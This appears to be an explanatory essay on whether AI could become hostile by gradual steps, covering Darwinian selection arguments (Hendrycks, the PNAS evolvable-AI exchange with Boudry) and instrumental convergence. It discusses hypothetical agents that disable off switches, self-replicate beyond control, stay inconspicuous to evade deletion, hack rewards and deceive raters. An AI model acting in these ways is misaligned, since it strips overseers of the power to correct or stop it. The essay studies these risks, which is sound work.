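# Gradual paths from simple algorithms to hostile advanced machines

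## What it would mean for machines to become hostile by degrees

Machines that work against people might one day arise from simple algorithms through a series of small changes, most of them useful to somebody. No single change would produce a hostile machine, and nobody would have chosen the outcome. Biologists explain eyes and wings by similar series of small changes. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* came out, a reader of Charles Darwin raised the question of whether machines could develop in this way.

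That reader was Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the Christchurch *Press* printed on 13 June 1863, he traced machinery from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, and concluded that people were making their own successors without anyone having to intend it. He thought usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants, with bulky clocks shrinking by stages into watches. In time machines would be in charge, and would treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs. Machines could not yet reproduce, and so depended on people "for even the continuance of their species", but Butler expected people to work at removing this obstacle because it suited them. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, though it is hard to tell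 how much of the letter he meant seriously. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, by Taylor and Dorin, nonetheless counts him among at least three authors who wrote at length about evolving, self-reproducing machines in the twenty years after 1860.

Butler, in *Erewhon*'s preface, recalls enlarging the letter in 1865 and again for the novel, which appeared in 1872. In the novel, the writer of a treatise against machines fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are changing, and warns in *The Machines* that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Butler did not explain how a machine could make something more complicated than itself. A machine tool is normally more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines built by machines must get simpler with each generation, yet living things descend from far simpler ancestors. The mathematician John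 von Neumann proposed an answer in lectures of 1949. He argued that automata below a certain threshold of complexity can build only simpler ones, while those above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of elementary parts. Taylor and Dorin describe his design in *From Idea to Reality*. A building unit follows a description on a tape, a copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates the two. Given a description of itself, the machine reproduces, and a chance alteration to the tape passes to the offspring, which may then do more than its parent could. Rocha, in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, stresses that von Neumann wanted the minimum complexity for evolution, since he regarded mere self-copying, which crystals can do, as trivial. The design shows only that such evolution is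 logically possible, since von Neumann left out fuel, repair and the origin of the first such machine, but programmers have since written much smaller self-copying programs that do evolve.

### Search, training and selection

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to follow, such as a method for sorting a list. For many problems nobody knows a procedure, so programmers write a program to search for one. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random. The program scores them, copies the better ones more often, makes small random changes to the copies and repeats the process. If it copies each candidate in proportion to its score, the selection step is equivalent to natural selection as population geneticists model it, according to *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019).

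Present language models come from a different kind of search, gradient descent. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts and that fix how it behaves. Large models have billions of them. Training needs a measure of error, which engineers call the loss. For every weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program nudges all the weights that way at once. In symbols:

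θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight) and η for the step size. For example, a network might have a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)². At w = 1 the slope is −4, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Further steps bring w closer to 3. In practice the program estimates the slope from a small random batch of data, which makes the method *stochastic* gradient descent. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes the estimate as the true gradient plus sampling noise. The noise can help by carrying the search across a flat or slightly unfavourable stretch where the exact method would get stuck.

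Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes vast amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts each next fragment. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, but it is not yet a useful assistant. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, and people, another model or an automatic test score them to provide a reward signal. Training then adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

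A reward signal only stands in for what developers want, so a model can score well on it without doing what they meant it to measure. This is called reward hacking. For instance, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may write a program that recognises those tests and prints the expected answers.

A trained model by itself turns text into more text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. None of this requires changing the model's weights, so a model that has been answering questions can send mail, edit code or rent a server once somebody connects it to the necessary tools.

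Natural selection requires three conditions, which biologists associate with Richard Lewontin: things are copied, the copies vary in ways that they pass on to their own copies, and some variants leave more copies than others. Those variants then become more common, whether or not anybody wants them to, so selection needs no designer or loss function. A variant's fitness is the average number of copies it leaves compared with its rivals, and small differences in fitness compound. A variant that starts as 1 per cent of a population and leaves 10 per cent more copies in each generation than the rest will make up half the population after about 48 generations.

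A machine can reproduce even if people do the copying. The treatise in *The Machines* answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system by comparing them to red clover, which nobody denies reproduces, even though it needs the bumblebee to do so.

Ordinary gradient descent does not meet the three conditions. It changes a single set of weights step by step, with no population in which one variant could leave more copies than another. Its changes are also not blind like mutations, which arise whether or not they help, because each step follows the direction in which the estimated loss falls. Some theorists consider these differences minor. Frank derives a single equation, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, for natural selection, gradient descent and several other kinds of learning. The change in the parameters equals a force f towards improvement, scaled by a metric M, plus a bias b and noise ξ.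 *Direct From Darwin* (2026) builds on this result and argues that a population under selection climbs a gradient of fitness without anyone having to compute it. It also cites a proof by Kucharavy and colleagues that a certain class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in the limit. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) says there is little harm in counting gradient descent as selection, even though the gradient biases the variation. It compares gradient descent to the breeding of domestic animals, which satisfies Lewontin's conditions although nobody calls it natural selection.

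The common equation describes how a search moves but not what the force points towards, which matters more for the question of hostile machines. In gradient descent, developers set that direction by writing the loss, whereas in natural selection the force points towards whatever leaves more copies, without anyone choosing it. Training AI is therefore more like breeding than like evolution in the wild, and breeding is close to what Butler had in mind when he made usefulness the selector. But all three conditions for natural selection can also hold among whole models. Developers copy model files exactly and easily, derive new versions from old ones, and distribute some versions far more widely than others. It is a separate claim that this selection would make machines selfish.

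### Misaligned and hostile

A system is *misaligned* if it pursues outcomes that its developers and users did not intend. It is *hostile* if what it pursues regularly leads it to act against people's interests or control, whether or not it has anything like the ill will that the word suggests. Pursuing an outcome here means continuing to steer towards it when circumstances change, which a system can do without a mind.

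A thermostat switches the heating on when its sensor reads below the setting and off when the sensor reads above it. Suppose the owner sets it to 20 degrees and mounts it beside a draughty window. It will hold the air by the window at 20 degrees and overheat the rest of the house. Nobody intended this, so one can call the thermostat misaligned in a small way, but it would be odd to call it hostile. The same rule heats the house properly once the owner moves the sensor, so the waste came from the placement and was not a regular result of the thermostat's goal. The owner can also turn the dial or cut the power, and the thermostat does nothing to prevent either.

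A conventional computer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer across a network, is hostile because it runs on machines without their owners' consent, and does so every time because its author wrote it to spread. It is not misaligned unless it spreads further than its author intended. Worms prove that software can be hostile without intelligence or feelings, but they are poor evidence for a gradual path because someone deliberately built the hostile program. An ordinary worm also doesn't evolve, because its copies are identical and selection requires heritable variation.

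The hard case is an agent that disables its own off switch to finish a task. If a user asks it to complete a long computation, it may find that the computer will shut down before the end. The user wanted the computation, but not an agent that stays on against instructions, so an agent that disables the switch in order to finish is misaligned. Whether it is also hostile depends on whether the behavior is "regular", as the definition requires. If the agent accidentally deleted the shutdown program while clearing disk space, there is no reason to expect it to do so again when the disk has room. But if it disables the switch whenever a shutdown would interrupt the work, and leaves it alone whenever the shutdown comes afterwards, the behavior follows from what the agent pursues. The agent is then hostile by the definition, even though its goal was an errand that a user gave it.

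Distinguishing between these two explanations requires repeated trials in which the shutdown threatens the task in some cases and not in others, because one alarming transcript is not enough. An agent that disables the switch in every second run is worse than one that does so in one run in a thousand, but there is no natural place between those rates to draw the line. A developer could therefore move from the milder agent to the worse one without passing a point at which the machine clearly became hostile.

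### Four senses of gradual

A path is gradual if each of its steps is small compared with the whole change, however quickly the steps follow one another. The treatise in *Erewhon* dwells on the "extraordinary rapidity" of mechanical progress, and small steps in quick succession can add up to a large change in a short time. A step can also be small in one respect and large in another, so "gradual" means little unless we specify what is changing.

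A system's design changes gradually if each version's code, data and training differ little from the previous version's. Its ability changes gradually if each version can do slightly more. Its conduct is what it actually does, and this would change gradually if, for example, it evaded supervision a little more often with each release. Human control is people's practical power to correct, stop or replace the system.

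People can lose control of machines that never misbehave. In the last of the machine chapters, also headed *The Machines*, the treatise describes complacent opponents who expect "so gradual" a change that people and machines never fight. It expresses horror at the idea that anything could supersede the human race. Shortly before this, it warns that people already depend so heavily on steam that suddenly withdrawing it would bring anarchy. A rival writer in the novel objects that machines are only extra limbs, which would make depending on steam no more a form of servitude than depending on one's legs. The objection has some force, since needing a thing differs from obeying it. But the power to switch a machine off becomes less useful as the harm from using it grows, and that harm can grow even if the machine behaves well.

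An invented example shows how the four senses come apart. A developer releases five versions of an agent, each with somewhat more training than the last. For the agent to copy itself to another computer takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed. The successive versions get a single step right 80, 85, 90, 95 and 99 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent and the agent cannot retry, its chance of completing the whole sequence is the single-step rate raised to the fiftieth power:

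| Version | Success on one step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 85% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 95% | 8% |
| 5 | 99% | 61% |

Design and single-step ability change by small, fairly even amounts across the five releases. Conduct changes more abruptly, at least to an observer who counts only finished copies, which are almost absent for three releases and common by the fifth. Control changes even more abruptly, because the developer can stop the agent completely only until a copy is running on a computer that nobody watches. The developer did not decide to build a machine that escapes at any of the five releases. Real agents retry and recover from mistakes, which would change the figures, but smooth change in one of these quantities is still weak evidence that the others will change smoothly.

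Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of such a path. Theoretical arguments about selection and goals show what to expect if their premises hold. Experiments with evolving programs show what selection produces when copying, heritable variation and unequal success are all present, in worlds small enough to observe completely. Training experiments on language models test whether a small fault grows into broad misconduct. The history of design choices helps to show which features later systems inherit. Tests of AI agents can show whether present systems have the abilities that copying and rivalry would require. Events in real networks and markets show what has happened outside experiments, though their causes are harder to separate. Measured trends and forecasts provide evidence about how fast the changes are coming.

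## The argument from natural selection

Copying, heritable variation and unequal success can all occur among AI models, but we cannot infer from this alone which models would spread. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, proposed an answer in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and much of the later debate responds to it. He argues from two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the precautions that would otherwise let people decide what AI systems are like. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, although nobody set out to make them so. It would not help much if some developers built unselfish agents, since others would build less scrupulous ones that outcompeted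 them.

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that increases a thing's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon vanish from the lion population. Selfishness in this sense is broader than hostility. Hendrycks says that an AI which automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, yet such a system may follow every instruction and let its owner switch it off. An argument that selection favours selfish systems therefore needs further steps to show that it favours systems that act against human control.

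### From competition to selfish agents

Hendrycks thinks AI development easily meets Lewontin's three conditions. Agents will vary because companies, armies and private users will adapt them to different purposes. Each generation will resemble the last because developers modify earlier versions, reuse datasets and imitate whatever works. The resemblance needn't be exact for the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's average value changes between generations, to apply. Some agents will also spread further than others, as products do. His example is the web browser. Internet Explorer lost its users as it fell behind the changing web, Microsoft issued its final version in 2022, and the company's newer browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

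Browsers show that the conditions for natural selection are easy to meet and that meeting them implies little. Decades of selection gave browsers tabs and pop-up blockers. The nearest thing to self-preservation was Microsoft's decision to stop users from removing Internet Explorer, and the browser still declined. The argument therefore depends on which traits would help an AI agent spread.

Selection favors agents that are useful, but also agents that only seem useful. People who rate a model's answers reward what they believe to be true, so training can teach a model to flatter them or leave out inconvenient facts. An agent that is hard to switch off also has an advantage. If a firm relies on one agent for its daily operations and can easily remove another, it is more likely to still be running the first a year later. An agent that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, who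 then has reason to keep it. An agent ordered not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one ordered never to break it, and will do better whenever it can take an illegal shortcut undetected.

Hendrycks tells a story, which he labels speculative, in which these advantages build up in small steps. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction they stop, because checking slows things down. They then give the agent vaguer tasks, and later a bank account and authority over other agents. Companies that refuse to do the same fall behind. Once AI systems develop their own successors, people have less influence over what the successors are like, and the systems with the fewest constraints change fastest.

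He also expects this to happen quickly, since selection depends on the number of generations and AI generations could be very short. Their length depends on what counts as a generation. Anyone can copy a finished model or edit an agent's instructions in minutes, whereas training a large new model takes months. Fast selection would therefore act at first on instructions, tools and minor adjustments, and much less on what models learn in large-scale training.

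Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already reduces safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, and its decisions are much harder to explain. Language models acquired abilities that their developers discovered only after release. People understood each of these systems less well than the one before, but developers took each step deliberately to improve performance, and a chess program that nobody can interpret still only plays chess. The history supports the claim that competition makes people accept opaque systems, but not the claim that it has made any system selfish.

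Natural selection sometimes produces altruism, mainly when help goes to relatives or to others who are likely to return it. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people, because AI systems may eventually stop needing human help. But he thinks the outcome could still be changed. Worldwide coordination could suppress the competition that selection depends on, and he proposes designing AI agents' motivations carefully, constraining what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

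### Breeders and ecosystems

Three years later, in April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a more biological version of the argument, *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. According to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, the article concerns AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. "Major transition", a term from a book by Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, refers to the few events in the history of life that changed how living things store and pass on information, or that joined separate organisms into larger ones.

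The authors distinguish two settings. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria of success and control which systems reproduce, as a farmer does with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, systems spread in an open environment, and the ones that persist and multiply succeed. Much current work is clearly breeding, including methods that generate variants of a prompt or a model, test them and keep the best. The authors think some techniques are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce altered versions of themselves. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), he points out that scores on coding tests chosen by people still largely determine which of these agents leave offspring. He seems to be right about that system, since an agent that was good at spreading but failed the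 tests would not get to reproduce.

Evolvable AI could change in ways that animals cannot. If an agent works out how to do a task and saves the method in a file, every later copy can start with it, whereas a weightlifter's children do not inherit the muscles. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which announced the article, stresses this inheritance of acquired traits and the possibility of improvement by design instead of by lucky mutation.

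Agents could also borrow ready-made parts. Bacteria often become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes that quite different bacteria have already evolved. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, by the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, describes the counterpart envisaged in the PNAS paper. A language model would predict what function it needed to replicate and survive, find existing code that performs it, and build it in. One such step could add a complete ability, so the make-up of a population might change gradually while the abilities of individual agents jumped.

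The three authors think AI could become dangerous before it reaches artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they suggest that a more critical milestone may be the point at which evolvable AI is complex enough to evolve further complexity, which recalls von Neumann's threshold. Their example of danger without intelligence, as The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports, is the rabies virus, which has five genes and no nervous system, yet alters the behaviour of dogs and other mammals so that they bite and pass it on. *Robot Evolution* (2021) had already argued that robots that evolve physically might need only animal-level intelligence to do serious harm, particularly if many of them cooperated as ants and wasps do. AI might also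 do harm without attacking anyone. AI systems and people already draw on the same energy and computing power, and TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* relays the warning that an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

The rabies comparison is imperfect because the virus evolved its ability to manipulate mammals through a very long period of selection inside them, and no AI system has a similar history. A language model might not need one, since it learns from human writing how people respond to threats, flattery and requests. But then the danger would come from training, and natural selection would only spread it.

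The authors' other main comparison is with antibiotics. Heavy use of an antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, the authors expect that any attempt to eradicate evolving AI that is less than 100 per cent efficient "will select for the capability to circumvent the control". How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has, though simple arithmetic shows which ones are needed.

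### A spreading variant and attempts to remove it

The figures here are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose that one in every hundred copies of some agent is a variant that grabs extra computing resources, and that in each generation the variant leaves 5 per cent more copies than the ordinary agent. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each time. After n generations the ratio is:

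r = (1/99) × 1.05ⁿ

The variant makes up half of all copies when r reaches 1. That requires 1.05ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. This takes about three months at one generation a day, and nearly a century at one a year.

Now suppose that people find and delete a share c of the variant's copies in every generation. The growth factor becomes 1.05 × (1 − c), and the variant declines once this falls below 1, which happens when:

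c > 0.05/1.05 ≈ 4.8%

People can reduce the variant's share without finding most of its copies. If they delete 10 per cent of its copies in each generation, the growth factor is 0.945, and the variant shrinks from 1 per cent of all copies to about 0.005 per cent after 94 generations.

This assumes that every copy of the variant is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that one in a hundred of the resource-grabbing copies takes amounts too small to attract notice, and that its descendants do the same. These inconspicuous copies start as one in ten thousand of the whole population. People go on deleting 10 per cent of the conspicuous copies in each generation but never find an inconspicuous one:

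| Generation | Conspicuous copies | Inconspicuous copies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 45 | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.17% |
| 94 | 0.005% | 0.98% | 0.99% |
| 189 | almost none | 50.5% | 50.5% |

For the first 45 generations, the policy works, cutting the resource-grabbing copies to about a sixth of their original share. By generation 94 they are back to that share, but almost all of them are now inconspicuous, and by generation 189 they are the majority. Anyone who counted only the copies that the search could detect would think the problem was steadily disappearing. The deletions do delay the variant, which would otherwise have reached half the population in 94 generations, but they leave a population on which further deletions of the same kind have no effect.

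Either of two changes would alter the result. If the variant loses more than 4.8 per cent of its copies by staying inconspicuous, it declines without further intervention. Alternatively, if inspectors examined randomly chosen copies thoroughly enough to recognise both kinds, and deleted 5 per cent of each kind per generation, both would decline slowly. The PNAS paper is right that imperfect control favours whatever evades it, but such control can still work if evasion reduces copying enough or if variants cannot pass on the ability to evade.

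### Domesticated machines

The illustration rests on the assumption that a variant's own conduct determines how many copies it leaves. If a company decides how many copies of each model to run, a variant has an advantage only if the company gives it one. Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this point in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025).

The argument uses a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully things copy themselves, whether small changes tend to have small effects on success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations with many small variations and accurate inheritance are paradigm cases. Computer viruses that never vary are marginal cases, and so are empires, which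 grow at different rates but have no clearly defined offspring.

AI development is some distance from textbook evolution. Engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, they sometimes redesign systems from scratch, and they take ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent tangle instead of branching. Boudry and Friederich conclude that these conditions weaken natural selection. But they acknowledge that bacteria also exchange genes across lineages, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. The PNAS paper cites borrowing and improvement by design as grounds for alarm. A process can be more dangerous even if it ranks lower on Godfrey-Smith's scale, which measures how closely a process resembles textbook evolution.

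Boudry and Friederich attach most importance to whether an intelligent agent does the selecting. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the criteria. Hendrycks says in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it determines what selection will produce. For example, breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing those that attacked people or not breeding from them.

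Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes that control. By this standard AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping complete control over their reproduction.

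This objection to inferring selfishness from Lewontin's conditions is sound, but it is less convincing about deception. A clever agent might understand what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without ever provoking an effective response, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. The inconspicuous variant in the illustration is one way this could happen without cleverness. The variant has to arise once, escape detection and pass on whatever made it hard to detect. Nobody has shown that developers' methods of making new models from old ones would meet those requirements.

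Competition between companies need not erode safety either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and airlines lose money when safety fails. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious lapses in Pan Am's security and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has too many uses for anyone to list all the ways it could fail, and because engineers do not understand the inner workings of large networks as well as they understand a reactor. They reply that farmers bred plants and animals for millennia without knowing any genetics, with only occasional bad surprises such as potatoes that turned out poisonous. The comparison with aviation works best for harms that are as visible as a plane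 crash and that customers can avoid by switching to a competitor. It works less well for harms that are discovered late or that affect people who never bought the product.

Boudry and Friederich would not call the selection blind even if AI systems took over their own design, because the systems would plan their successors. That counts against a Darwinian prediction of what those successors would be like. But people would still have lost control of the systems' reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich agree that some such scenarios deserve to be taken seriously.

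### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in their April article that the comparison with domestic animals gives false reassurance. Farmers select for fur colour or the taste of milk, which has no effect on whether they can control the animal. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which narrows the cognitive gap on which human control depends. Boudry replies that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have made them far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. His example shows that skill can grow without any drive to dominate. It is less relevant to agents that write code and operate computers, because escaping control would require the same skills that developers select for in these agents.

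The PNAS paper also objected that domestication assumes someone is in charge. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, alter it and pass it on. A company may select for docility, but platforms may later select for engagement or for getting past filters, and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that domestication doesn't require central control, since thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan. He argues that breeders' varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems would converge on the same selfish type, and that if a criminal breeds a vicious model, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions.

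That assigns the blame correctly, but it leaves out people who have no bad intentions. Boudry himself says that the farmers' decisions were often unconscious, and Darwin used "unconscious selection" as a bridge between deliberate breeding and nature. If thousands of users each kept the agent that got the most done, without asking how, they would be selecting unconsciously, and none of them would be choosing the overall result.

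Quillette published a magazine version of Boudry's essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and PNAS printed a condensed version, *Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat*, in July 2026. The original authors, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, answered in the same journal. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports their point about tests. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, and will then occur about ten times in a million uses.

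Müller and colleagues add that deception, whether evolved or trained, would give AI agents leverage over people, which the agents could use to gain further abilities, including replication. They also cite experiments in which AI agents copied themselves. They say this ability did not evolve but makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, they call for immediate regulation under the precautionary principle. Under that principle, as formulated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

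Boudry continued the argument on his own website in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), where he objects that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of going without a technology. He cites the ban on Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and blames the ban for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. He allows that a principle against catastrophes may be reasonable where the damage would be irreversible. On testing, he accepts that people will have to judge AI systems from the outside, and repeats that dog breeders always did so.

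His main disagreement concerns deception. A moth with misleading markings on its wings knows nothing about them, but the genes for the markings spread because predators fall for them. According to Boudry, a language model has nothing comparable at stake once it is deployed, and it produces deceptive text because it learned from people's writing and continues a story in which deception fits. His point doesn't extend to training, where an answer that misleads the person rating it does become more likely as a result, so a feedback loop exists at that stage. Boudry had argued earlier that laboratories train out deceptive behaviour, which makes deception reduce fitness, but this applies only to the deception they detect.

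### What both sides accept

Still, the two sides agree that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say that superintelligent systems competing in this way could pose a grave danger to human societies. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, though he expects some to get out eventually by accident or malice. The PNAS paper calls for the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central, absolute and complete human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) adds that computers could succeed humans only if they learned to replicate without any human help and kept getting better at it.

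They disagree about how close this is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects something like the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He mentions one exception, the late Pleistocene, when humans, a uniquely intelligent species, exterminated several species of large animals that were much less intelligent. He thinks feral AI systems would be in a different position because they would face benign, domesticated AI systems as well as people. His argument therefore depends on the domesticated systems staying capable and loyal.

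Agreement in principle also gives regulators nothing to measure. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but say it will be hard to base governance on. They propose assessing how evolvable a deployed system is, counting both the model and the whole arrangement around it. That would suit intermediate cases better than a choice between two labels, since a system can move from one scenario towards the other in small steps.

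### Merging with machines

Hendrycks and his critics all treat people and machines as separate populations. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey considers whether the two could become a single evolutionary unit, an idea he has since pursued with Michael Hochberg. One precedent is the complex cells of animals and plants, which descend from two microbes that reproduced separately until one came to live inside the other. Rainey distinguishes such events, which create a new and clearly defined unit of selection at a higher level, from transitions that change only how living things store and transmit information.

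A person and an AI system would form such a unit only if selection acted on the pair. Pairs would have to differ, pass on their differences to later pairs, and leave unequal numbers of successors. A family whose children inherited an assistant that had adapted to their parents for years would partly meet these conditions, but a person who switched assistants whenever a better one appeared would not.

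A merger gives some reason to expect less open conflict, because neither partner would gain by destroying the other if they could reproduce only together. But people could still lose control. Mitochondria, which supply animal cells with energy, descend from one of the two original microbes and have since lost most of their genes and the ability to live alone. People could likewise become dependent in the way the treatise in *Erewhon* warns about.

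### How far the analogies reach

Most of this debate consists of analogies, and an analogy that refutes a general claim may not support a prediction about AI. Domestic dogs refute the claim that heritable variation and unequal success always produce creatures that are selfish towards people. On the other side, rabies refutes the claim that only something intelligent can manipulate an intelligent animal. Neither example shows that any outcome for AI is more than possible.

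The comparison with antibiotics rests on a shared mechanism. When people remove some variants of bacteria or software more readily than others, and the difference is heritable, the variants that are harder to remove will become more common.

Track records are weaker guides because the reasons behind them may not carry over. Parasites seldom wipe out their hosts, partly because they would then die out too. A self-replicating program needs electricity and hardware, but it needs people only as long as people supply those. Aviation became safer under rules and incentives that AI companies may not face. The worked example also depends on quantities that biology cannot supply, such as how reliably an AI system's hidden traits pass to its successors and how much staying hidden disadvantages a system. Measuring them requires experiments on the programs and models themselves.

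## The argument from goals and optimisation

Natural selection can make machines hostile only if some of them leave more copies than others. The argument from goals and optimisation applies even to a single system that developers train to do difficult things well. According to this argument, such training produces a system that plans towards goals, and those goals differ slightly from the ones its developers intended. Many different goals call for the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, so even a small difference could set the system against people.

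### Different goals, the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. A robot cannot play chess while it is off, so one that planned well enough would resist being switched off. More computing power would improve its game, so it would try to get more, if necessary by breaking into other machines. It would also protect its goal from alteration, because a robot that came to prefer draughts would play less chess. The robot would do all this without having been given a goal of surviving or acquiring resources, and Omohundro expected such behaviour unless designers took specific steps to prevent it.

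The philosopher Nick Bostrom split the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so we cannot count on an intelligent machine to work out what is right and then want it. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same means are useful for very different goals, including preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

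The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Intelligence and particular goals could still go together in practice, as Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, though he doubts that moral insight would cause this. A system built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. Carlsmith also distinguishes a machine with Bostrom's incentives from other technological dangers such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up. A planner that sought power would regularly do both, which makes it hostile in the sense defined earlier.

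An incentive may still be too weak to matter. An agent might disable its off switch to finish a long computation, but it would gain little by doing so if the computation took only five minutes. The argument therefore applies more strongly to systems whose goals extend further into the future and which have less to lose by disobeying.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the thesis follows from rationality alone. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he uses decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and keep more options open later. He finds no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

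The bias towards keeping options open gives the argument some support. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves three others within reach. If each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent does best by staying on in three cases out of four. But this figure depends on how we divide up the outcomes. An agent might care what people do after they switch it off, and if we count three versions of that future as separate outcomes, shutdown is as likely to be the best choice as staying on.

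A better reply is that nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. Developers train agents to complete long projects and make money, and staying in operation and having more computing power are plainly useful for both. The thesis therefore applies to such agents without any theorem about random desires. But this defence narrows the thesis, which originally covered almost any intelligent machine that anyone might build.

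### How training could produce the wrong goals

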